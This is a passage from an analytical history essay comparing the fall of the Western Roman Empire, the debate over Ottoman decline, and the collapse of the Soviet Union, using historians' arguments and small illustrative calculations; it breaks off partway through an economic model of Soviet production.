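The second threat developed in northern Europe. According to Heather, farming beyond the Rhine and Danube became much more productive in the first four centuries AD, and populations grew. Rome did much to speed this growth. Its frontier garrisons bought food and leather from across the border, its traders bought amber and slaves, and its emperors sent annual gifts to friendly kings. War leaders fought over this wealth, and some groups banded together to resist Roman attacks. By the third century a few large confederations, such as the Franks and the Goths, had replaced many small groups.

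This resembles the diffusion that Gilpin describes, except that wealth and organisation spread more than any particular technique. It made migrating groups more powerful. In the first century, a Germanic group could field a few thousand warriors at most, and Heather thinks the Roman army would have destroyed it. By 440, the Visigoths in southern Gaul and the Vandals in North Africa could each field a few tens of thousands.

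In Heather's account, the Huns triggered the fall by advancing from the steppe and pushing other peoples into the empire in two waves, in 376–380 and 405–408. Rome could have dealt with each group alone, but so many at once destroyed armies and overran the provinces whose taxes would have paid for new ones. When the government lost control, landowners could not move their estates, so they made terms with whoever was locally dominant. In History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?*, Heather adds that none of the empire's internal limits was new or had brought it down in the previous five hundred years.

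Heather calls the impact of the Huns entirely contingent. That is reasonable for the particular waves of 376 and 405, but perhaps not for the overall risk of such waves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that large groups arrived at random, once every 25 years on average, and that the army needed five years to recover from each. The chance that the next group would arrive before the army had recovered is 1 − exp(−5/25), or 18 percent. Over two centuries, with eight such intervals, the chance of this happening at least once is about 80 percent. Once Rome's neighbours had grown strong, groups might therefore have been bound to arrive too close together eventually.

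Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), also stresses invasion and the loss of taxes that followed. He is best known for showing how much ordinary people lost, as good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins became rare across much of the west after the fall. Other historians see more continuity. *Collections* (2022), a series of essays on how bad the fall was, found a good deal of continuity in language, literature and religion, and a more complicated picture in politics and cities. The two findings are compatible, since a bishop could go on writing Latin in a town that no longer made roof tiles, but neither establishes what caused the fall.

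### Civil war as the opening

Guy Halsall reverses the order of cause and effect, arguing that the breakdown of Roman politics let outsiders in. In *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe*, Halsall (2017) argues that the empire had at least 400,000 well-equipped soldiers and that no barbarian confederation could have threatened its existence. *The Barbarian Hordes That Never Were*, a review essay on a later book by Heather, also denies that any hordes could have destroyed the empire.

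Fourth-century emperors lived near the frontiers, in cities such as Trier, and kept their best troops with them, mainly to deter Roman rivals. An emperor close at hand could give offices to the local elites, which tied them to the government. This arrangement needed an able adult emperor who could keep handing out rewards and balancing one region against another. In 381 the emperor Gratian moved his court from Trier to Milan, which annoyed Gaul's aristocrats, and two years later the commander of the army in Britain overthrew him. Another civil war ended in September 394, when the eastern emperor Theodosius destroyed the western field army at the river Frigidus. Theodosius died four months later and left the empire to his two young sons, Arcadius in the east and Honorius in the west.

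Neither of Theodosius's sons learned to govern. Courtiers fought for control of them and neglected the provinces, and the payments that had kept friendly kings in power across the frontier became unreliable. Britain rebelled in 406, and usurpers and loyalists then wore out what remained of the western army by fighting each other. Roman troops had largely left the Rhine to Frankish allies, who fought hard but failed to stop the Vandals, Alans and Sueves from crossing it.

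Walter Goffart also plays down invasion. In *Barbarians and Romans* (1980), he argued that the government settled many barbarian soldiers by assigning them shares of tax revenue instead of confiscated land, and called the fall "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". Halsall accepts that the government delegated taxes this way as it ran short of money. Over two generations the practice tied troops to local aristocrats, who then needed an emperor in Italy less.

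Halsall and Heather disagree partly about who counts as an outsider. By 440 the leading "barbarians" had grown up inside the empire, and many of the younger ones probably had Roman mothers. Heather treats them as immigrants whose arrival started the collapse, while Halsall sees them as another set of factions in Roman politics, which wanted commands and imperial marriages much as Roman generals did.

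The order of events gives only a partial answer. The civil wars of 383–394 certainly came before the second wave of migration, which supports Halsall's view. The British revolt is harder to place, because the Rhine crossing may have happened at the end of either 405 or 406. If it happened in 405, the rebels could have been reacting to the invasion. Even the first wave had a political cause as well as a Hunnic one. The emperor Valens had attacked the Goths in 367–369, ravaged their land and cut off most of their trade. Halsall thinks this discredited their leader and set off the civil war in which the Huns intervened.

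### A century of hinge points

The Goths arrived on the Danube in late summer 376, exactly a hundred years before the last emperor in Rome was deposed, as Heather notes in another article. Valens was then far away on the Persian front. He ordered his officers to admit and disarm one group and keep another out, but they did not have enough troops to do this. Local officials exploited the starving refugees, who rebelled. In 378 Valens attacked them near Adrianople without waiting for Gratian's army, because he wanted the victory for himself. He and most of his army died there.

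A more patient emperor could have avoided the battle of Adrianople. The battle destroyed the eastern army, but the east recovered. The west suffered later and indirectly, because the shortage of soldiers led the government to recruit Goths in whole units under their own commanders, including Alaric.

Stilicho, the half-Vandal general who governed for Honorius, kept Alaric in check for years. In August 408 Honorius had him executed after a palace intrigue, and Roman soldiers massacred the families of Gothic recruits in Italy. The recruits joined Alaric, who sacked Rome in 410. If Stilicho had lived, the city would probably have escaped, but the Vandals would still have been across the Rhine and Gaul in revolt. The damage was partly reversible. By 416 the general Constantius had defeated the usurpers and was using the Goths against the Vandals and Alans in Spain. The historian Orosius, writing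 in 417, thought the crisis was over.

Constantius became co-emperor in 421 and died suddenly the same year. Nobody killed him, so his death comes close to the natural experiments that Jones and Olken use. Rival generals fought over his position, and the Vandals defeated a Roman army in Spain. Honorius died in 423, and his heir, Valentinian III, was four years old. The Vandals crossed to Africa while the generals were still fighting. If Constantius had lived another fifteen years, he might well have kept them out, so this is the turning point where a longer life had the best chance of saving the west.

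In 439 the Vandals took Carthage. North Africa fed the city of Rome and was one of the west's richest sources of tax. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax and must spend 40 on its court, officials and garrisons, which leaves 60 for a field army. If it loses provinces that pay 30, its revenue falls by less than a third, but the money for its field army falls by half. Recovering territory did not immediately restore the lost revenue. In 445 the government cut taxes in two damaged African provinces to an eighth of their old level.

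The general Aetius, who had beaten his rivals by 434, had too few good troops to fight in Gaul and Africa at once. In the year Carthage fell, the Goths killed his deputy in Gaul. A stronger garrison might have saved Carthage, but the extra troops would have had to come from another front. In the 440s Aetius made peace with the Vandals and recovered some ground in Gaul, until Attila the Hun invaded in 451.

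Attila died in 453. The next year Valentinian, thinking he no longer needed Aetius, killed him himself, and in 455 two of Aetius's former bodyguards killed Valentinian. Valentinian had no son, so his death ended a dynasty that every region recognised. It also broke the alliance with the Vandals, whose king had betrothed his heir to Valentinian's daughter. The Vandals sacked Rome within months. If Valentinian had spared Aetius, the coalition might have lasted for some years, though Aetius was about sixty and Africa was already lost.

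The most ambitious attempt to regain Africa came in 468, when the eastern emperor Leo sent a huge fleet in support of the western emperor Anthemius. Its commander, Basiliscus, granted the Vandals a truce near Carthage, and they used the time to prepare fire ships and burned much of the fleet at anchor. The expedition could have succeeded, since a smaller eastern force conquered the Vandal kingdom in 533–534. Victory would have restored the revenue from Africa, but it would not have solved the West's political problems, because the general Ricimer would still have commanded the army in Italy. Ricimer had already killed the capable emperor Majorian, and he brought down Anthemius in 472.

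The events of 476 mattered little by comparison. When the army commander Odoacer deposed the boy emperor Romulus that year, the west had already spent more than three of the previous 21 years without an emperor. If Odoacer had stayed loyal, he would have preserved the title of emperor and little else. Halsall finds almost no sign that people at the time thought the empire had ended for good.

Each of the six crises before 476 could have gone better, but that does not make the whole fall an accident. If the government had a 70 percent chance of surviving each crisis, it would have had only a 12 percent chance of surviving all six (0.7⁶). This calculation overstates how likely the fall was, because it treats the crises as independent when they were connected. Had Constantius lived, the Vandals might never have taken Carthage, and two fleets might not have been lost in campaigns against them.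 The west would probably have lost outlying provinces such as Britain under most rulers, but its complete disappearance by 476 seems to have depended much more on how particular events turned out.

### Why the east survived

Any cause that acted just as strongly on the eastern empire cannot have been enough to destroy the western one.

| Proposed cause | Experience of the east |
|---|---|
| Taxes and bureaucracy | It kept the same system for well over a century |
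| Christianity | It was at least as Christian as the west |
| Young or incapable emperors | Arcadius was ineffective, and his son Theodosius II succeeded at seven |
| Loss of a field army | It needed perhaps a decade to recover from Adrianople |
| Rebellious Gothic generals | Gaïnas rebelled and lost in 400 |
| The Huns | Attila ravaged the Balkans and extracted tribute |

The fourth row is evidence against treating any one defeat as decisive, and the third is evidence against Halsall if we read him as blaming only the boy emperors. Any of the six factors could still have mattered when combined with something found only in the west.

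Geography is the best candidate to explain why the western empire fell while the eastern empire survived. Ward-Perkins points to the narrow straits beside Constantinople, which the Goths and Huns in the Balkans could not cross. Beyond the straits lay Asia Minor, Syria and Egypt, which paid most of the eastern empire's taxes. Strong walls protected the capital. In the west, an army that crossed the Rhine could march through Gaul into Spain, then make a short sea crossing to Africa.

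The seventh century tests this explanation. The eastern empire flourished for a century after 476 and even reconquered Africa and Italy. Then Arab armies came from the south, where no strait blocked them, and took Syria and Egypt within about a decade. The German chapter *Roms Untergang* treats the rise of Islam as the decisive break in the eastern empire's history.

The east was also richer, so it could pay Attila to stay away and still afford the fleet of 468. And it was lucky that Persia mostly kept the peace in the fifth century. Politics may have helped too, since Constantinople was the obvious centre of power, whereas aristocrats in Gaul and Italy each wanted the western court near them and resented a government that favoured the other.

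The main flaw in this comparison is that the two halves of the empire affected each other. An eastern army had wrecked the western one at the Frigidus. Alaric rebelled first in the Balkans and then moved to Italy, and Attila turned west after years of plundering the east, so the west suffered some of the attacks that the east escaped.

### What depended on the emperor

The deaths of rulers and the youth of their heirs mattered most in 395, when Theodosius left the empire to his sons, and in the years after 421, when Constantius died and a small boy became emperor. An emperor who did not age would have spared the west both crises, but not civil war. Gratian was a grown man when his general overthrew him, and Theodosius was experienced and victorious when his army destroyed the western one. Usurpation needed only distant commanders with their own troops, and the violent deaths of many earlier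 emperors show that it had long been a risk.

Better judgement would have helped in more cases. Valens need not have attacked the Goths in 367 or fought them in 378 without waiting for the western army, Honorius need not have killed Stilicho, and Valentinian III need not have killed Aetius. But emperors also made decisions with old information, which better judgement could not have prevented. Heather estimates that Roman administration moved at about 45 kilometres a day. If Valens was some 1,500 kilometres by road from the Danube in 376, a report and his reply would have taken more than two months.

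The other causes did not depend on any weakness in the ruler. Persia would have tied down troops and money under any emperor, and the peoples beyond the Rhine would have grown stronger unless Rome had given up the trade, gifts and garrisons that held its frontier together. The Huns would eventually have reached the same open plains. A line of long-lived and sensible emperors might have kept Italy and Africa for generations, but they would have had to fund the defence from the same harvests, against stronger neighbours than Augustus faced.

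## The Ottoman Empire and the dispute over whether it declined

Historians disagree about whether the Ottoman Empire went through a long decline, though they agree that the Western Roman Empire lost its power. The Ottomans were a Turkish Muslim dynasty that started with a small principality in Anatolia around 1300 and took Constantinople in 1453. When Sultan Süleyman the Magnificent died in 1566, they ruled from Hungary to Yemen and from Algeria to Iraq. Their empire lasted until 1922. If it declined for all of the 356 years after Süleyman's death, its decline alone lasted longer than the average empire in Arbesman's or Ciliberti's data.

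### The decline thesis

The historian Bernard Lewis gave the best-known account of this decline in a 1958 article, *Some Reflections on the Decline of the Ottoman Empire*, and a 1961 book. The article covers government, economic and social life, and moral, cultural and intellectual change. It concludes that the late empire was still medieval, or had become medieval again, and that such a state could not last in modern times.

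The strongest form of the decline thesis begins with the rulers. The sultans up to Süleyman were able men who had governed provinces before taking the throne. Later sultans grew up confined to the palace and left government to favourites, who sold offices to people who recovered the price by squeezing the peasants. Meanwhile the conquests stopped, American silver drove up prices, and the old cavalry became useless against infantry with guns. Officials and scholars who looked down on European learning let the empire fall behind in weapons and science. On this view, the failed siege of Vienna in 1683 and the defeats that followed only exposed a decline that had begun a century earlier.

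### Complaints from people who had lost

Much of the evidence for early decay came from the Ottomans themselves. From the late sixteenth century, officials and scholars wrote a growing number of treatises called *nasihatname*, or advice for kings, which warned the sultan that the state was decaying and proposed remedies. *Decline of a "Myth"* (Çalışır, 2011) describes the most famous, which Koçi Bey wrote for Murad IV around 1630. He placed the empire's golden age under Süleyman and blamed the decay on courtiers and palace women who interfered with the grand vizier, and on outsiders who got land and offices through connections and bribes.

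Yet the first treatise of this kind dates from 1541, in the middle of Süleyman's reign. Lütfi Pasha, who wrote it, had been Süleyman's grand vizier until the sultan dismissed him that year. In 1669 Hezarfen Hüseyin placed the golden age earlier, in the reign of Selim I, who had died in 1520. Not everyone believed in a golden age. In a work by the poet Veysî, Alexander the Great appears in a dream and tells Ahmed I that there have always been abuses.

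Many of these writers had lost out through the changes they described. Under the old system, the state gave a cavalryman the tax revenue from some villages, called a *timar*, in return for service in war. It also took boys from Christian families and trained them as soldiers and officials. As warfare began to require paid infantry, the government took back many timars to raise cash, and Muslims from ordinary families entered careers that palace-trained men had kept for themselves. Anyone who had risen under the old rules was likely to see this as corruption. The historian Mustafa Âlî, one of the most influential critics, had repeatedly failed to get the promotions he wanted.

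In *Genres of Power*, Ferguson (2010) argues that the Ottoman writers mistook the effects of a growing commercial economy for moral failures. Spanish reformers were writing many similar tracts at about the same time. Ferguson also thinks that talk of decline helped to sustain the empire by encouraging reform, but this is harder to show. Murad IV, for example, reformed the timar system in 1633–34 without following Koçi Bey's advice.

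Complaints of Ottoman decline could be self-interested and still be true. The scholar Katip Çelebi wrote his treatise around 1653, after a council meeting about a real budget deficit, and blamed heavy taxes and corrupt officials. The English diplomat Paul Rycaut, who had no Ottoman career to protect, also thought in 1668 that the empire was past its best. But he added that its guns were as well cast as any in the world and that it won back in one place what it lost in another. The treatises are good evidence that Ottoman institutions were changing, but they cannot show whether the changes weakened the state.

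### The case against decline

In the 1960s historians began to check the thesis against other records. Norman Itzkowitz showed in 1962 that free-born Muslims had risen through the bureaucracy to the highest posts in the eighteenth century, which did not fit the idea that good government had depended on slaves of Christian birth. Linda Darling studied tax administration between 1560 and 1660 and found that the finance department kept working and adapted its methods as the old land system broke down. She also warned against hindsight, because a historian who knows that the empire later fell can turn any early difficulty into a "seed of decline".

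The claim about weapons has held up worst. Gábor Ágoston's work on cannon and gunpowder, as Çalışır summarises it, shows that the Ottomans kept an advantage over the Habsburgs and Venice in firepower and supply until the end of the seventeenth century. Jonathan Grant compared navies and found that the Ottomans were adding sailing warships in the 1640s and 1650s, while Venice began building its own only in 1667. The two fleets stayed balanced through the first half of the eighteenth century. Grant objects to measuring the Ottomans against England, France and Holland, which were not their usual rivals. But comparing them with Venice makes them look better, because Venice was losing ground too.

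Baki Tezcan reinterprets the weakness of the sultans in *The Second Ottoman Empire*. In May 1622 the 17-year-old Osman II was about to leave on a pilgrimage to Mecca. Most of the jurists and the central army suspected that the journey was a cover for plans that would harm them. They enthroned his uncle Mustafa, and the next day Osman was strangled in prison. Historians had usually treated his overthrow as a soldiers' riot and a sign of decay. Tezcan asks why the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the removal of James II in 1688 count as advances towards limited government in England, while the killing of Sultan İbrahim in 1648 and the deposition of Mehmed IV in 1687 count as decline.

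The depositions followed some rules. Leading jurists met to decide whether the law allowed them to remove the sultan, and one family of jurists helped to depose three generations of the dynasty. The janissaries, the sultan's infantry, came to resemble the wider population as shopkeepers and craftsmen bought their way into the corps. Kafadar and Quataert, whose work Tezcan builds on, treated the janissaries as a political force with some popular support. Sir James Porter, a British ambassador in the eighteenth century, called the Ottoman government "a species of limited monarchy".

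Tezcan's comparison shows that a weaker sultan did not have to mean a weaker state. But the janissaries also used their power to protect their privileges. They blocked military reform under Selim III and overthrew him in a revolt in 1807. Tezcan himself accepts that the empire declined in some areas, so the dispute is partly about which areas matter most.

### What reached the treasury

The treasury's accounts are a better test of decline than opinions of the sultans. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, converted the figures in the surviving accounts into tons of silver and compared them with those of nine European states. In the sixteenth century, only France and Spain had larger revenues than the Ottomans. By the 1780s, Ottoman revenue was barely higher than in the 1560s, while most European states had increased theirs sharply. The result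 is much the same when Karaman and Pamuk add an estimate for the troops that cavalrymen and provincial notables supplied.

Ottoman revenue declined from the late sixteenth century to the end of the seventeenth, and reforms then raised it significantly in the first half of the eighteenth. In those decades the Ottomans held their own against Austria, Venice and Russia, and in 1739 they recovered Belgrade. Revenue fell again after 1750, and the Ottomans lost most of their wars against Austria and Russia in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Defeats can also reduce revenue, so the timing alone does not show which caused the other.

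Karaman and Pamuk also give rough sizes for armies, in thousands of men.

| | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | 90 | 130 | 120 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |
| Russia | no figure | 52 | 408 |

In 1700 the Ottoman army was larger than the Austrian and Russian armies combined. Eighty years later the Ottoman army had hardly shrunk, but the other two together were more than five times its size. This is relative decline with little absolute decline, the pattern that Gilpin and Kennedy describe.

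A state's revenue in silver can be written as

revenue = population × income per head × price level × share of income taken in tax.

The Ottoman population stayed at about 20 million from 1550 to 1800, while many European populations doubled. Central revenue stayed below roughly 4 percent of Ottoman income, whereas most European governments had raised their share to between 5 and 10 percent by the 1780s. A simplified example shows the effect of roughly similar changes. Two states start out equal, and one stays the same. In the other, real income per head does not change, but the population doubles, prices rise by half and the government doubles its share of income. Its revenue is then six times as large (2 × 1.5 × 2), but it can buy only four times as much because soldiers and weapons also cost half as much again.

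No sultan could have done much about population or prices, but the government had some control over its share of taxes. The Ottomans were taxing people at least as heavily as before, but the share of those taxes that reached the central treasury fell from 46 percent in 1527–28 to 25 percent in 1661–62.

The main reason was tax farming, in which private investors paid the government for the right to collect a tax. Contracts usually lasted one year at first and later three or more, and from the end of the seventeenth century investors could buy them for life. The government got a large sum at once and smaller payments afterwards. Suppose a tax could bring in 100 a year, and the treasury sells the right to collect it for 300 now and 50 a year. After six years the treasury has received as much as it would have by keeping the tax, and it then loses 50 a year. When the buyer died, the state often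 failed to get the tax back. A government fighting for survival might still accept such terms, and so might a vizier who did not expect to be in office six years later.

Some historians see advantages in the new arrangement. *Partners of the Empire* describes provincial communities in the eighteenth century that chose notables to manage taxes and local affairs, with the central government's approval. A textbook chapter, *Ottoman Crisis and Adaptation, 1566-1768*, concludes that such changes let the empire thrive well into the eighteenth century. Karaman and Pamuk reply that this kind of history neglects what the government lost by giving up so much revenue. They think lack of money helps explain the army's outdated equipment and poor discipline, since the janissaries rarely received their full pay on time.

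The figures also show a difference between the Ottoman Empire and England that Tezcan's comparison leaves out. As Parliament grew stronger, the share of English taxes that reached the treasury rose to about 90 percent. The janissaries and notables limited the sultan's power without giving him a larger or steadier income in return. The government and the notables signed a formal agreement in 1808, but neither side kept to it. Limits on a ruler can therefore strengthen or weaken a state, depending partly on whether those who impose them also agree to fund it.

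The empire recovered in the nineteenth century. Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries in 1826, built up a new army and took back much of the notables' power. Measured in silver, central revenue rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War. Silver lost over half its value against gold after 1870, so the rise in gold was probably closer to sevenfold, which was still far larger than any the state had managed in the previous two centuries. But European economies were industrialising, so the Ottomans remained behind most of their rivals. They also borrowed heavily abroad from 1854 and stopped paying their debts in 1876.

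The decline thesis is therefore wrong that a general decay began in 1566, but the empire did lose power relative to its rivals, above all after it began a losing war with Russia in 1768. In *The Ottoman Empire, 1700–1922*, even Donald Quataert, a critic of the thesis, treats the defeat at Vienna as a permanent reversal.

### From fratricide to seniority

The Ottomans changed their rule of succession in the middle of this supposed decline. Earlier sultans had sent their sons to govern provinces, and when a sultan died, the son who won the throne killed his brothers. In 1595 Mehmed III had nineteen brothers strangled, some of them small children. Killing brothers removed a new sultan's most dangerous rivals but risked ending the dynasty. When Mehmed died in 1603, his heir Ahmed I was 13 and childless, and he let his only surviving brother, Mustafa, live.

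Ahmed died in 1617, and the court passed over his young sons for Mustafa. In the following decades it became normal for the throne to go to the oldest man in the dynasty, while the other princes waited in the palace under guard. Osman II and Murad IV still had brothers killed, but nothing like the massacre of 1595 happened again. But the new system brought sultans to the throne with little or no experience of government. Mustafa was mentally unfit to rule and lost the throne twice.

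Tezcan counts ten Ottoman reigns between 1603 and 1703, six of which ended in deposition. The average reign of ten years and the rate of deposition are almost the same as under agnatic seniority in Kokkonen and Sundell's European data, and far worse than under primogeniture. The Ottoman throne later became safer. Six more sultans lost the throne between 1703 and the abolition of the monarchy in 1922, or fewer than three per century.

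Confinement in the palace cannot explain the problems of the late sixteenth century, including the war, drought and rural revolt of the 1590s, because the three sultans who followed Süleyman had all trained in the traditional way, by governing provinces. After 1617, the state's fortunes also depended less on the sultan's ability than the decline thesis implies. Mehmed IV became sultan at six, and in 1656 the court gave almost unlimited power to Köprülü Mehmed Pasha, a grand vizier in his seventies, whose family dominated the government until 1683. Çalışır credits the family with restoring order, taking Crete from Venice and Podolia from Poland, and avoiding deficits for a decade. But revenue continued its long fall until the end of the century.

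Süleyman II had spent most of his life in confinement before he came to the throne in 1687, but another Köprülü vizier recaptured Belgrade in 1690. Mustafa II insisted on leading his army himself, and the Habsburgs destroyed it at Zenta in 1697. Two campaigns prove little, but they show that an able minister could make up for a sultan's inexperience and that an energetic sultan could do great harm.

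Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability made little difference where others limited his authority, which suggests why weak sultans might have mattered less than Lewis thought. The jurists, viziers and soldiers who could depose a sultan could also govern without much help from him. If so, the empire was less able to benefit from another Süleyman but had some protection against a disastrous ruler.

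But survival is a low standard of success, and the empire survived partly because of foreign help. In the nineteenth century Britain and France wanted to keep Russia away from the straits at Constantinople, and they fought the Crimean War on the Ottoman side. Better sultans might also have recovered the lost taxes earlier than Mahmud II, who did so after 1826. The Ottoman case shows that a state can last for three centuries with many weak rulers, but those rulers may still have harmed it.

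### The choice of 1914

The Ottoman Empire entered the First World War after losing Libya and nearly all its remaining European land between 1911 and 1913. On 2 August 1914 a few ministers signed a secret alliance with Germany. On 29 October the Ottoman fleet, under a German admiral, attacked Russian ports on the Black Sea with the approval of Enver Pasha, the war minister. Several members of the cabinet resigned in protest. Four years later the empire had lost its Arab provinces and signed an armistice. A Turkish nationalist movement under Mustafa Kemal then fought off the partition of Anatolia and abolished the sultanate in November 1922.

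One view is that Enver and a few colleagues gambled away an empire that could have stayed out of the war. Britain, France and Russia had offered to respect its territory if it stayed neutral. The historian Mustafa Aksakal argues instead that Ottoman leaders widely feared partition and believed that only an alliance with a great power could protect them. They also had reason to doubt the offer, since Russia had been taking Ottoman land for well over a century. With another war minister, the attack might have come later or not at all, but the empire would still have been under pressure to choose a side.

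The Ottoman army's record in the First World War makes it unlikely that the state was about to collapse in 1914. The army defeated a British and French landing at Gallipoli and fought on several fronts until the last weeks of the war. A neutral empire would probably have outlived 1922. Whether it would have kept its Arab provinces for long is much less certain, because nationalist movements broke up even the victorious British and French empires within about fifty years. The date of the fall depended largely on the war, but the loss of such an empire at some time in the twentieth century depended on it much less.

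The sultan in 1914, Mehmed V, had spent decades in confinement before he took the throne at 64, and he had almost no say in the decision to enter the First World War. A stronger sultan might have stopped Enver, though Nicholas II and the German emperor Wilhelm II had far more power than Mehmed and both took their empires into the same war.

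## The collapse of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had about five million soldiers and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985. It ceased to exist in December 1991 without a foreign invasion. Historians who argue about why it collapsed often have different events in mind. Growth slowed for about three decades. After 1985 the leaders cut back the country's commitments abroad and began to allow more political freedom. In 1990 and 1991 the economy shrank by almost a quarter, and the 15 republics became separate states. A good explanation of the slowdown in growth may not explain much about the break-up.

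### Thirty years of slowing growth

Soviet growth was fastest in the 1950s. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* puts the growth of labour productivity in that decade at 6 percent a year, twice the rate of the 1930s. Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, then more slowly each decade until it was falling in the 1980s. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and workers' education.

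Easterly and Fischer blamed falling returns on investment. Japan and South Korea also grew by piling up capital, but Soviet industry found it unusually hard to replace workers with machines, so each new machine added less. Suppose an economy doubles its capital three times with the same workforce. If machines replace workers fairly easily, each doubling might add 41 percent to output. If they are poor substitutes, the first doubling might add 30 percent, the second 13 and the third only 5. (The example gives capital and labour equal weight and uses elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily one replaces the other, of 1 and 0.4.)

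This explanation now looks less secure. Beare's *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* identifies an error in the calculations that changes the results substantially, though Easterly and Fischer published a reply. Allen's *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* rejects diminishing returns altogether and attributes the slowdown to disastrous investment decisions after the country ran out of surplus labour, and to the diversion of research to the military. If Allen is right, better planners could have kept growth higher. But growth slowed under four leaders, from Khrushchev to Chernenko, so the mistakes were not limited to one of them.

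The slowdown was also far from a collapse. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, points out that output per head rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987, and that growth was slow by then but still positive. More pessimistic estimates put growth at about zero in the early 1980s. Poor countries have stagnated for longer without breaking up.

### The cost of being a superpower

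Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic decline pushed Moscow towards retrenchment, a deliberate reduction in its foreign and military commitments. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, even on the CIA's rather generous estimates. Over ten years, that gap would shrink the Soviet economy by only about a tenth relative to the American one. But Soviet output had never exceeded 57 percent of American output, so the Soviet Union had to grow faster than the United States to remain a challenger.

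The Soviet Union was also spending a much larger share of its income on the Cold War than the United States was. Defence took 15 to 20 percent of GDP in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share, and foreign aid took about another 2 percent. Moscow sent its eastern European allies energy and raw materials in return for goods mostly too poor to sell elsewhere. By Gorbachev's account, the military received 20 of the 25 billion roubles the state spent on science. Yet in 1987 the country produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced about 8.7 million. By then, Western firms were sharing the cost of new technology across borders, but Soviet firms were not part of these arrangements.

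The defence burden explains why Soviet leaders wanted change better than it explains why growth slowed. If the government had moved 5 percent of GDP from weapons to new factories, and each rouble invested had raised annual output by 5 kopecks, growth would have risen by only a quarter of a percentage point. Easterly and Fischer likewise found that defence spending did modest damage to growth.

Oil exports at the high prices of the 1970s had hidden some of the weakness by paying for foreign grain and machinery. But the world price fell by more than half between late 1985 and the middle of 1986, which no Soviet ruler could have prevented. This left the government with less room for mistakes but did not bankrupt it at once. The country's balance of payments in convertible currencies was slightly positive in 1986, and the deficit became very large only in 1990.

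Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence comes from men who disliked Gorbachev. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the attempted coup against him in August 1991 and had good reason to claim afterwards that the Soviet Union could have carried on the Cold War. But he told an interviewer that the country lacked the power to oppose so many rich states and had to find an alternative to the arms race. Soviet leaders had also shown signs of restraint before Gorbachev took power in 1985. Brezhnev's government slowed the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 the Politburo ruled out sending troops into Poland. Gorbachev at first planned higher military spending and escalated the war in Afghanistan. He turned to deep cuts only in 1988, after his attempt to speed up the economy had failed.

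Robert English, a scholar of Soviet foreign policy, gives ideas a larger role. *Russia and the Idea of the West* (English, 2000) traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to an intellectual revolution among liberal academics and officials. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), English accuses Brooks and Wohlforth of favouring material causes at the expense of these "new thinkers". He accepts that economic decline was necessary for reform but denies that it was sufficient. Brooks and Wohlforth reply in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002) that they called retrenchment the most likely response, not an inevitable one, and that English does not estimate how likely the alternatives were.

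Neither side can quantify that likelihood, but the evidence from hard-liners suggests that most leaders would soon have cut the military budget, though not that most would have held competitive elections. A dictatorship can bring its soldiers home without giving up power, and Brooks and Wohlforth say they are explaining the change in foreign policy, not the break-up.

### Gorbachev's choices

The political scientist Archie Brown (2010) thinks that no other member of the Politburo would have opened up Soviet society as Gorbachev did, and that an authoritarian regime willing to use all its means of coercion has other ways to stay in power. *A Twenty-Fifth Anniversary Perspective* (Brown 2010) also argues that Gorbachev's colleagues did not choose him because he was a reformer. He already believed that the system needed reform and could survive it, but he hid how far he wanted to go. His selection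 resembles a natural experiment because the old men of the Politburo wanted a healthy leader, after three deaths in under three years, and unintentionally chose a radical.

Gorbachev's background may have made him more willing to give up weapons. Zubok observes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev were obsessed with nuclear arms, while Gorbachev had been a party secretary in a farming region and began to deal with the subject only about five years before he took power.

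Zubok's book *Collapse* (2021) is much more critical and concentrates on what Gorbachev did to money, the party and the republics. A 1987 law gave state enterprises more control over their earnings, and many used it to raise wages. The government was already losing alcohol tax revenue because of a campaign against drinking it had begun in 1985. It covered its growing deficit largely by printing money while keeping most prices fixed, so people had more roubles but little more to buy.

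| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (percent) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 | −13 |
| Budget deficit (percent of GDP) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| Internal debt (percent of GDP) | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 | no figure |

These figures, which Brooks and Wohlforth compiled, show that the deficit more than quadrupled while output was still growing, so recession cannot have caused the first part of the fiscal crisis. Harrison reports that shop prices would have had to rise by 19 percent in 1985 to match what people could spend, and by 27 percent in 1988. That was a serious problem, but a government willing to raise prices could probably have dealt with it.

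Gorbachev meanwhile weakened the Communist Party, which enforced his orders. In September 1988 he disbanded the party departments that supervised industry, which the Hoover Institution calls the last vestiges of central control. Partly competitive elections followed in March 1989. Politicians in the republics could now win support by opposing Moscow, and the party no longer had an effective way to discipline them.

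### When threats stopped working

Harrison asks why an economy that had grown for decades should suddenly shrink, and answers with a model of a dictator and a producer. The dictator can pay to monitor production, which prevents theft, and can reward hard work or punish idleness. The producer then decides how hard to work. In its simplest form, the dictator can keep output high only if he finds a reward *r* for which

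*f* + *s* − *m* > *r* > *e* − *p*.

Here *f* is the extra output from hard work, *s* is what the producer would steal if nobody monitored her, *m* is the cost of monitoring, *e* is the burden of the hard work on the producer, and *p* is the punishment she expects for idleness. The left side is the most the dictator can afford to pay, and the right side is the least the producer will accept.

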